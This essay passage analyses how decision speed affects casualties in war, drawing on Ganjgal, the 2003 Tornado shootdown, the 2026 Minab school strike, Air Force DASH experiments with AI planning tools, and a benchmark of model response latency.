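Speed may also matter much more for some injuries than for others. *Impact of prehospital medical evacuation (MEDEVAC) transport time on combat mortality* (Maddry, Perez and colleagues, 2018) examined 669 American casualties with moderate to severe injuries and a median transport time of 36 minutes. Survival fell with longer transport only among people who had both lost a limb and suffered a torso injury whose bleeding a medic can't stop by pressing on the wound. For people who had lost a limb without such a torso injury, transport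 time made no clear difference, perhaps because a tourniquet had already stopped the bleeding.

The explanation is convincing, but it rests on very few cases. In the group that seemed to benefit from speed, only six people took over an hour, and one of them died (16.7 percent). Maddry and colleagues also found that patients with long transport times tended to leave hospital sooner than those with short ones. The most likely reason is that helicopter crews hurried most for the worst injured, which would hide some of the benefit of speed in all of these studies.

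Together, the studies suggest that faster evacuation saved lives in Afghanistan, probably between 100 and 300. The 135 extra deaths in the simulation amount to an increase of 1.4 percentage points in deaths before treatment. Median transport time fell by 47 minutes, so this averages about 3 extra deaths per 10,000 casualties for each minute of delay. But the added risk per minute must be far higher for someone bleeding into the chest and close to zero for someone with a broken arm.

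These studies timed the whole journey from the call to the treatment facility, without separating the time spent approving a flight from the time in the air. Some of the time saved may well have come from faster approvals. In Vital Record's *New research shows golden hour trauma care saves lives on the battlefield*, Kotwal said that leaders had streamlined the procedure and so got the wounded to care sooner. Gates also asked for weekly updates and wanted an explanation whenever a flight took more than an hour. A minute spent on approval presumably harms a bleeding patient as much as a minute of flying. But the rate of 3 in 10,000 does not apply to troops waiting for artillery, because most of them are not yet hurt.

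### The ambush at Ganjgal

The battle of Ganjgal is more direct evidence on approvals, although it is a single case. At about 5:30 a.m. on September 8, 2009, 106 people set out on foot for a village in eastern Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Army's account, *Battlescape*, 90 of them were Afghan soldiers and border police, and most of the rest were American advisers. They expected to discuss improvements to the mosque with the village elders. When the leading Americans were within 100 meters of the village, insurgents opened fire from the houses and surrounding slopes.

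The McClatchy reporter Jonathan Landay was with the column. In a dispatch that Daily Kos reprinted in part, he wrote that Captain William Swenson, an adviser to the border police, began calling for aircraft or artillery at 5:50. Swenson was told that no helicopters were available. Landay also wrote of earlier assurances that air cover would be five minutes away, in a passage quoted in Long War Journal's *4 Marines, 9 Afghan troops killed in Kunar ambush* (2009).

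An operations center at a nearby base handled the requests for artillery. It allowed four salvos in the first hour, and three were ineffective. The column also needed smoke shells to hide its withdrawal. Swenson told investigators that a fellow officer asked seven times before getting any, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Oversight Review* (2013). Army News Service reported that the nearest smoke landed 400 meters away, too far to hide anyone. Swenson said that most of the casualties occurred while the troops were pulling back without smoke cover.

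Three Marines and a Navy medic had been at the front of the column and were trapped near the village. At about 6:30, the others lost radio contact with them. From 6:39 a.m. until 4:15 p.m., the operations center authorized no more artillery.

Swenson heard at least three times that helicopters were "another 15 minutes away". Two scout helicopters arrived at 7:15, 85 minutes after the first call. They attacked the insurgents' positions so the column could carry its wounded down the valley. Around noon, a rescue helicopter crew found the four missing Americans dead. Eight Afghan soldiers and an Afghan interpreter also died in the ambush, and an American sergeant, Kenneth Westbrook, died of his wounds a month later.

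### What the investigators found

An Army colonel and a Marine colonel investigated the ambush. Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*, a McClatchy story about their findings, gives the fullest account of the refusals. A helicopter gunship was minutes away, but an officer refused to divert it because it was supporting another operation and the requests had not come through brigade headquarters. The investigators called the decision "technically correct on procedural grounds" but "devastating in its consequences". It took more than an hour to authorize air support and get it to the valley, and the investigators thought it highly probable that the four missing Americans died during that time.

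Nobody knows when the four men died, so this remains a judgment, but the timeline supports it. If a gunship had left soon after the 5:50 call and taken ten minutes, it would have arrived about half an hour before the radio contact ended. When the scout helicopters arrived later, the column managed to withdraw, which also shows that air support could change the fight.

The reasons the artillery failed were less clear-cut. One of the two majors responsible told the investigators that the requests were garbled or incomplete, that the targets were close to the village, and that the operations center didn't know where friendly troops were. The investigators accepted that heavy radio traffic had caused some confusion, but they didn't accept that this explained nearly ten hours without artillery. The base's commander was on leave and the deputy was elsewhere. The two majors came and went, leaving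 a captain from the night shift in charge for more than four hours after the fighting began.

Poor communication made this worse. Because of the terrain, Swenson had to relay his messages to the operations center through a group of scouts. He believed that the scouts had described the danger accurately and that the center still failed to understand how urgent it was. Staff normally learn more about a situation while they coordinate, but at Ganjgal the center spent hours on the problem and still knew very little about it.

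Two people lower in the chain of command did react quickly. *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010) quotes a passage from the investigators' report praising a fire support sergeant and an Air Force controller who tried early on to get support to the valley. Both were "overruled by higher echelons". Referring the decision upward therefore meant that people who understood the battle less well refused support that the sergeant and the controller had been quick to back.

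According to Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010), the delay was partly due to planning the artillery and air support without the right people. But Swenson said that the artillery plan was sound and that its execution failed. The column had targets planned in advance, and Swenson called for fire on them as soon as the ambush began. Planned targets had brought shells within minutes at the National Training Center, but they helped much less at Ganjgal because the operations center could still refuse each request.

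### Did the rules on protecting civilians cause the refusals?

Two months before the ambush, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, issued a directive on protecting civilians. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) reports that the directive told commanders to limit air support against houses and other places likely to contain civilians. Troops who met insurgents in a residential compound could, for example, withdraw and wait for them to come out. The directive did not prevent commanders from protecting troops in direct combat.

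Landay's first report said commanders had cited the new rules when they refused artillery, even though the column had repeatedly told them that the attackers weren't near the village. The investigators later concluded that the directive had not caused the failure. Swenson told them the directive had made leaders reluctant to approve difficult requests, and that the operations center had turned requests down because civilians and their houses were too close. The inspector general reviewed the handling of Swenson's Medal of Honor, not the battle itself.

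These accounts can be reconciled. The directive allowed artillery in a case like this, so the investigators could reasonably say it didn't require a refusal. But an officer who has lost track of a battle and expects to be held responsible for any civilian deaths may refuse a request that the rules permit. Swenson was complaining about that reluctance. A clearer picture of the valley or a more senior officer willing to take responsibility might have overcome it.

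The restrictions also had benefits. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the use of air support, which had figured in about 30 to 40 percent of major clashes, fell significantly after the directive. The Red Cross's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* links the directive, and the changes in training and tactics that followed it, to many fewer civilian casualties. McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, kept most of the rules in 2010. Stars and Stripes reported that his version prohibited air and artillery strikes whenever a commander could not assess the risk to civilians, except in self-defense and in two other cases that officials kept secret. Under a rule like this, a headquarters with poor information will often have to refuse strikes, and how long the troops wait depends on how quickly it can find out who is near the target.

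*Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010) argues that the officers at Ganjgal were probably more afraid of hitting their own side, whose location they didn't know, than of killing civilians. The article retells an experience of Josh McLaughlin, who handled fire support for a battalion in Iraq in 2008. A platoon under attack asked for a 500-pound bomb on a mosque from which insurgents were shooting. McLaughlin's team repeatedly checked the location with the platoon, matched it to a building on their imagery, and received clearance. As the jet began its final approach, someone higher in the chain of command called off the strike. McLaughlin then watched the soldiers clear a different mosque from the one his team had targeted. That mosque was too new to appear on the team's latest imagery, so every check had confirmed the wrong building.

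## When does deciding faster kill more people?

Deciding faster kills more people when the skipped minutes would have revealed a mistake. In Iraq, though, McLaughlin's team kept checking a mosque against outdated imagery, and another ten minutes of the same checking would have made no difference, while a recent photograph might have.

Suppose a share *p* of the targets that reach a commander are wrong. Information that exposes such a mistake takes *m* minutes to arrive on average, and is equally likely to arrive in any minute. If the commander waits *t* minutes and calls off any strike that turns out to be a mistake, the chance of striking a wrong target is

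*p* × e^(−*t* / *m*)

If 5 percent of targets are wrong and each error takes ten minutes on average to correct, a force that waits one minute before each of 1,000 strikes would hit about 45 wrong targets. Waiting ten minutes would reduce that to about 18, and waiting half an hour to 2 or 3. But if nobody is looking for mistakes, the average correction might take ten hours, and a force that waited half an hour would still hit about 48 of the 50 wrong targets.

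### The Tornado shot down in 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet over Kuwait and killed both crew members. The best public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry.

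The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado was returning to its base and had just begun to descend. Its flight path fit the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. Their equipment queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should answer automatically with a code, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

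The Board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It did not say how many more seconds this would have taken. It also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

So haste contributed to these deaths, but the crew also lacked several other pieces of information that could have corrected the mistake.

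| What could have corrected the mistake | Why it didn't |
|---|---|
| An encrypted IFF reply | The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, and the aircrew didn't know |
| An unencrypted IFF reply | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| A wider picture of the air traffic | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Narrower criteria for a missile | The computer used criteria based on missiles from all over the world, not on Iraq's |
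| A change in the flight path | The crew fired first |

The unencrypted codes might not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF had lost power. But the Board thought a better picture of the airspace would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Without its own equipment, the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. Caplin (2004), the junior defense minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said there was no single cause.

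The misidentification also made the Patriot crew think they had little time to decide. If the object had been an anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. It was a Tornado returning home, so they had all the time they needed, but they had no way of knowing that. A false alarm about an incoming weapon is especially dangerous because it makes a crew think they have a target and no time to check it.

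Talbert (2026) writes in *The Triage Trap* that Patriot crews in 2003 trusted automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to the loss of two friendly aircraft. The Board's summary of the Tornado case, however, describes a crew short of observations of any kind. Talbert also notes that the Patriot followed fixed rules and had less autonomy than today's systems, so the case is evidence about trust in automation under time pressure rather than about modern AI.

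### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during active combat but didn't say what kind of weapon was used. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter.

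The Kuwaitis had reason to be on edge. Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones, and a drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot should first query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, identify it by eye. Even an aircraft with its IFF switched off is not a target unless it shows hostile intent.

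A Kuwaiti pilot in a hurry might have skipped these steps, but the early accounts do not include how long the pilot took to decide, and it was unclear whether the American aircraft had their IFF on. The former pilot thought the missiles probably came from behind, and a pilot behind another aircraft is not usually in immediate danger from it. A tense pilot can also misidentify an aircraft without rushing. Nothing reported in those first days connected the shootdown to AI.

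### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

Little of the official record is public. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission said a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The Pentagon's inquiry sent its findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. Explanations for the strike therefore come mostly from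 people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

These people largely agree that the information was old. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the preliminary investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise described a probable intelligence error on the target list. Military records still labeled the site a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps.

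Bloomberg later published the most detailed account, citing officials involved in the inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, relays much of that account, but its headline claims more than the reporting does. By 2017, new walls and entrances had separated the school from the military compound next to it. A 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database.

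The bad record was therefore years old when the war began, so haste in February 2026 did not create it. The analyst's correction was about seven years old by then, but it had never reached the people choosing targets.

Haste may still explain why nobody caught the error at the end. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If they are right, this is the clearest sign that speed contributed to the deaths, because the people deciding already had the warnings. A US official gave CNN a broader explanation, citing failures that went back years and involved several layers.

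A school building is also a fixed target. The commanders may have had reasons to hit the neighboring base on the first day, but checking a recent image of one building would hardly have delayed the campaign. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope software could compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person.

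AI's role is more disputed. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven Smart System included the site among its recommended targets, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time spent working on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Some staff had reportedly expected it to detect stale intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had reported in March that former officials and others said people were responsible, and the retired General David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision.

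These accounts could all be true. Maven could have passed on a wrong record that people then approved, and none of the reports describes the software ordering a strike. Bloomberg also reported that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the site, after cuts reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. With so few specialists, even a slower campaign might have failed to identify the school.

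Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, but it still can't correct the military's main databases. The changes suggest that officials saw a gap in the checking, but they don't prove that the gap caused this strike.

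### Seconds per target

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Staff prepare many targets in advance and several teams can work at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone had to review the school. To judge how carefully people checked, we would need to know how long each reviewer spent on each target and what they looked at.

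The public debate mostly lacks these figures. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that AI had reduced the time needed to coordinate targeting in Central Command's region. Less time spent coordinating could mean fewer phone calls or less scrutiny, and the total time alone doesn't show which.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a congressional hearing on September 16, with witnesses including representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The concern is reasonable, but it is about what may happen and does not measure how long people spend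 on a target.

Another witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later raised a different objection, telling O'Connor in an interview that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war in Iran had surprised them. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. A force can lose lives through hasty strikes without getting closer to its goal.

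The best-known figure for how long people spend reviewing a target suggested by AI comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 on an Israeli system called Lavender. According to six unnamed intelligence officers, the system marked people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

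Israel's military denied using AI to identify people as militants. It said its software helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Talbert calls the reporting politically contested and uses Lavender only as an illustration. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because they can't tell from the rule how long officers spend examining each target when they are busy.

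If the allegation is accurate, an officer could approve 180 targets in an hour, and the system would have misidentified about 18 of them before the officer's check. Checking that the target is male would catch a mistake only when the system had marked a woman. A man with the same name as a militant, or with a militant's old phone, would pass. The Patriot crew had about a minute because they thought a missile was coming at them. An officer reviewing a list of names is usually under no such threat, so the army could have given its officers more time.

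More time might not be enough if the software has already narrowed the choice. Talbert describes a "triage trap", in which a system presents one target and filters out the alternatives before a commander sees them. The commander can then study that target for an hour without learning that the software had ranked another explanation second.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British practice a legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still turn a village against the force or divide an alliance. No fixed rule determines whether a force should strike, so that question takes longer to answer and is easy to drop when time is short.

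### Hours of waiting in Uruzgan

On February 21, 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing up to 23 civilians and wounding 12. A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for three and a half hours, so the attack was not a snap decision.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* describes the findings of Major General Timothy McHale's investigation. American special forces were working with Afghan troops in a village seven miles from vehicles carrying 30 civilians. The special forces' commander couldn't see the vehicles and depended on a drone crew in Nevada. The crew wrongly concluded that the civilians were insurgents hurrying to join the fight. Intercepted messages about insurgents gathering nearby made this conclusion easier to believe.

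Somebody spotted two children near the vehicles, but the drone crew led the commander to believe that only armed insurgents were on board. McHale found that the crew had ignored or played down any sign that the convoy was not an attacking force. Two command posts were supposed to analyze the drone's information and offer the commander alternatives, but failed to do so.

McHale credited the commander with "tactical patience" but concluded that "the time bought by that patience was wasted". In the formula above, *t* was more than three hours, but *m* was so long that the wait achieved little. The drone crew kept fitting new observations to the same interpretation. Each hour without a correction may even have made the commander more confident that this interpretation was right.

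The helicopter crew, who had a different view of the scene, stopped firing when they saw brightly colored clothing and realized that there might be women and children below. This took them far less time than the drone crew had already spent, but they had already begun the attack.

Waiting an hour does little good by itself. It helps if someone uses the time to get a closer look, or if a person who doubts the account can tell the commander directly. At Uruzgan, the children were the most important thing anyone saw, but the commander made the decision without understanding that they were there.

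### Does restraint cost soldiers' lives?

Waiting in order to protect civilians can also get soldiers killed, as it probably did at Ganjgal. General McChrystal made the same trade-off across the war in Afghanistan when he limited air support in 2009, and people have argued about the result ever since.

The rules seem to have protected civilians. According to the UN, NATO and Afghan government forces caused 596 civilian casualties in 2009, and airstrikes accounted for 61 percent of them. In 2010, the first full year under the rules, the UN's equivalent count fell 26 percent to 440, even though there were more foreign troops in the country. The rules didn't prevent every mistake, since the Uruzgan strike happened eight months after they took effect.

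Critics of the limits can point to American deaths in Afghanistan, which rose from just over 300 in 2009 to about 500 in 2010. Some troops under fire, like those at Ganjgal, waited for support that a less cautious headquarters would have sent.

But the rise in deaths is weak evidence against the rules. President Obama had ordered 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan, and fighting intensified as they arrived, so deaths would probably have increased under the old rules too. Roadside bombs caused many of the deaths, and an airstrike rarely helps once a bomb has gone off under a vehicle.

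Restraint may save soldiers as well. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), by Condra, Felter and colleagues, compared Afghan districts with similar earlier trends in violence. After a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians, an average-sized district had about six additional violent incidents over the next six weeks, which the researchers attributed to revenge. Comparing similar districts can't rule out every other explanation, and not every violent incident kills a soldier.

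Restraint endangers some soldiers and protects others. Refusing an airstrike endangers the platoon that asked for it within minutes, and an investigation may later name the dead. Soldiers who survive because a district stayed calmer will never know it, so the harm from restraint is much easier to see than the benefit. National casualty totals combine both effects. They also combine troops already in direct combat with troops who could withdraw and wait. A useful comparison would count these two groups separately, because waiting is much less dangerous for the second group.

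## Does AI decision support remove delay or move it?

AI decision support removes some delay and moves some to other steps. Software can now write a battle plan in under a minute, while people need about 19 minutes, but somebody still has to find the data, read the plan and approve it. The software also adds delays, because a model takes time to answer and AI agents that work together have to wait for each other.

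### The DASH experiments

The best measurements come from a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week round, software developers work with air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat, to build tools for one part of the managers' job.

In the April 2025 round, the task was to work out what a force could do about something it had found, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. According to Henley's official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), four companies and one military team built tools for this. American and Canadian battle managers fought a simulated battle without the tools, then a similar one with them. With the tools, their average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. The software responded to more than twice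 as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate.

The battle managers used the tools second, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Still, the sevenfold figure covers people and software working together. The speed figures from the next two rounds cover only the time the software took to produce recommendations.

In DASH 2, that summer, seven teams built tools to pick the best available weapon for a target. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, as Henley reported in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was again about the same as people's. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were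 valid, and the Air Force said a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Out of 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be invalid at 70 percent accuracy and 600 at 90 percent.

DASH 3, in September 2025, set a harder task. Seven teams built tools to write whole courses of action for operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. A course of action might combine a bomber's route with refueling, surveillance and attacks on air defenses. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew something to build on, so the crew still had work to do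 on those plans after the software finished.

### Limits of the comparison

Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the program, explained several limits of DASH 3 in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and allowed an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Real command networks are classified, so everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the usual data.

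The people and the software each received about 20 pages of background documents. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company whose tool scored 97 percent had prepared the documents by adjusting every spreadsheet and converting the text into a form its software could use.

These conditions favored the software, and the comparison set the best tool's 97 percent against 48 percent for people in general. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well an experienced crew plans an ordinary airstrike. But staffs in war also face unfamiliar problems and long documents, so the software's advantage could be real in some of the situations that matter most.

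Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan a force can carry out.

### Later rounds

In May 2026, the Air Force for the first time linked software for three planning steps: suggesting actions against a target, matching weapons to those actions, and adding the supporting forces each plan needed. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking a week earlier and completed five or six in about that time with the tools.

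If the team worked on one tasking at a time, each took about ten minutes. The software in the earlier rounds took less than a minute per step, so people probably spent much of those ten minutes reading, choosing and correcting. This account is one officer's recollection, and the team also had a week to practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that early trends showed much faster decisions but that the analysis was still under way.

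In another round in July 2026, a Space Force officer or enlisted member led the crew. Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that workload data supported the organizers' view that air and space crews face similar problems. This round also used an unclassified environment, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The series has therefore not yet shown how much time the tools save on the networks commanders use in war.

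### How much a faster step saves

Suppose a decision takes an hour, and the staff spend 19 minutes of it writing options. Software that cuts that step by 90 percent saves about 17 minutes, or 28 percent of the hour. Writing the options instantly would save only two minutes more.

In general, if a step takes up a share *f* of the total time *T*, and software cuts that step by a share *c*, the new total is

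*T* × (1 − *fc*)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step shortens a process only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. If the 13 steps in the Air Force's model took equal time and people did them one after another, making one step 90 percent shorter would cut the total time by about 7 percent.

The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but they may take longer. An officer who has spent 19 minutes writing a plan already knows what is in it, while an officer who receives one from software has to read it. If the staff read *n* options and spend *r* minutes on each, the total becomes

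*T* × (1 − *fc*) + *nr*

If each option takes ten seconds to read, reading about 100 options would use up the 17 minutes that the software saved. Reading all 6,000 options that one company's tool produced in DASH 2 would take nearly 17 hours, and reading the 300 or so for a single problem would take 50 minutes.

No sensible staff would read every option. Software can show the staff the highest-ranked few and store the rest, and the stored options may save time later. Ohlund argues that generating so many options keeps choices open as the situation changes. If a refueling aircraft breaks down, the staff may already have a plan that doesn't need it. But the ranking determines which options people see, so somebody has to make sure it is sound.

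Faster planning can also increase requests for approval. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts DASH, told SIGNAL Media that a human would always make the final decision, but that the number of decisions available was growing "faster and faster". An air battle manager lacks the authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace, so those options go to a commander who has it. If five times as many options arrive, the commander may become the bottleneck, like the officer at the busy artillery desk.

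Work can also pile up after the decision. Maven has sped up the Army's artillery process, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that guns will run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up too. A battery without shells can't help the soldiers in the valley, even if it receives the order quickly. Staff still plan resupply largely by voice, email and chat, using stock reports reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate.

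### Where the 72-hour air plan loses time

The standard 72-hour cycle for planning air missions shows how these limits work in a large headquarters. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found opportunities to speed it up with AI in stages that take up 60 of those hours.

The biggest change would come in allocation, when planners assign aircraft, crews and weapons to all the missions and decide the order of the missions. This takes about 12 to 18 hours. Delivery companies solve a similar problem every day, and software like theirs could produce a schedule in minutes. Planners would still have to review and revise it, so the whole stage might take a few hours. Writing the detailed orders could add almost no time to reviewing and approving them.

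Choosing weapons and planning each mission would change less. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI is unlikely to do these tasks reliably, although it could gather the information that experienced planners need.

These are estimates for a system that doesn't exist yet. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, although a 2024 Air Force manual describes much the same process and timeline.

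The main obstacle is getting data about the Air Force's own units. Suppose a target requires four cruise missiles of a certain type, and a squadron has two free pilots and two aircraft that can each carry two of the missiles. The software can't assign the pilots without a record of whether they are qualified to fire that missile, and that record may exist only in the squadron's files. If so, somebody has to call the squadron, and the planners again have to wait for a person to answer.

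The winning company in DASH 3 had prepared all its data in advance. A headquarters would have to continuously prepare data on every aircraft, crew, fuel depot and stock of weapons. The people who hold such data are sometimes reluctant to share it because others might misunderstand it or find mistakes. A Pentagon review called for better data sharing 20 years ago, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth again ordered the military to open up its data.

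Even with good data, speeding up one stage may not bring the strike forward, because the cycle runs to a fixed timetable. The headquarters locks its target list 36 hours before the day's missions begin. If allocation takes 3 hours instead of 15 but the deadline stays the same, the planners finish 12 hours early. A commander who wants to add a target at the last minute benefits only if the headquarters moves the deadline, perhaps to 24 hours before the missions begin.

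Late changes are difficult now because each new mission takes aircraft from another mission, which then needs a new plan for refueling and escorts. Software could work through these changes quickly and offer planners a few options, but someone would need the authority to accept one without sending the whole plan back through approval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless the military also changes who decides and who checks.

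Reports from the war against Iran give less detail about where the time went. Admiral Cooper of Central Command wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can cut processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. He also wrote that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. The speedup therefore presumably applies to the work around those decisions, and his statement doesn't show how long the decisions themselves took.

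### The time a model takes to answer

AI models also need time to answer. Many of them improve their answers by first writing out intermediate steps, called reasoning, which makes them slower. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, measured the effect of this delay when the situation keeps changing.

Lin and Wang's test uses eight invented scenarios. In one, software must pause the recording of a phone call whenever the customer reads out card details. New information arrives at regular intervals, and the model answers a set of questions each time. The application follows the latest answer until a newer one arrives. Lin and Wang measure "in-force accuracy", the share of time that the decision being followed is correct. An answer that was correct when given counts as an error once a change in the situation makes it wrong.

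Suppose a model is always right but takes *L* seconds to answer. Over *T* seconds, the situation goes through *K* periods, each longer than *L* and each with a different right answer from the one before. The in-force accuracy is then

1 − *KL* / *T*

If the right answer changes every 10 seconds and the model takes 2.35 seconds to respond, the correct decision is in force 76.5 percent of the time. This rises to 99.6 percent if the right answer changes every 10 minutes.

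Lin and Wang varied the interval between updates from 0.5 to 8 seconds and combined the results into one score that gives short intervals extra weight. They tested several OpenAI models running with little or no reasoning, and a fast commercial model called Jev.

| Model | Typical response time | Accuracy ignoring time | In-force accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% |
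| GPT-5.6 Terra, low reasoning | 2.13 s | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | about 1.4 s | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 2.44 s | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | about 1.3 s | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |

GPT-6 Astra almost never misjudged a situation, but its decisions were out of date for nearly half the time. Jev was wrong much more often, but it answered ten times as fast and scored higher. Skipping the reasoning helped Terra, which stayed fairly accurate without it, but hurt Luna, which did not stay accurate.

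The ranking depends on how fast the situation changes. When updates came every 8 seconds, Astra had the highest in-force accuracy, at 87.5 percent. Astra and Terra also beat Jev overall if every interval is weighted equally.

The best results came from pairing a fast model that answers first with a slow one that corrects it. The fast model Perplexity Decider scored 63.4 percent alone and 69.5 percent with corrections from the slower Astra. Such a pair needs a rule for late corrections. With updates every second, the fast model Jev scored 56.7 percent alone but 49.4 percent when corrections from the slower Terra could overwrite newer answers. A headquarters could make the same mistake by letting a careful assessment of an old situation replace a quick report on the current one. Lin and Wang calculated these results by combining separate recordings, so the scores don't account for any further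 delays from running two models at once.

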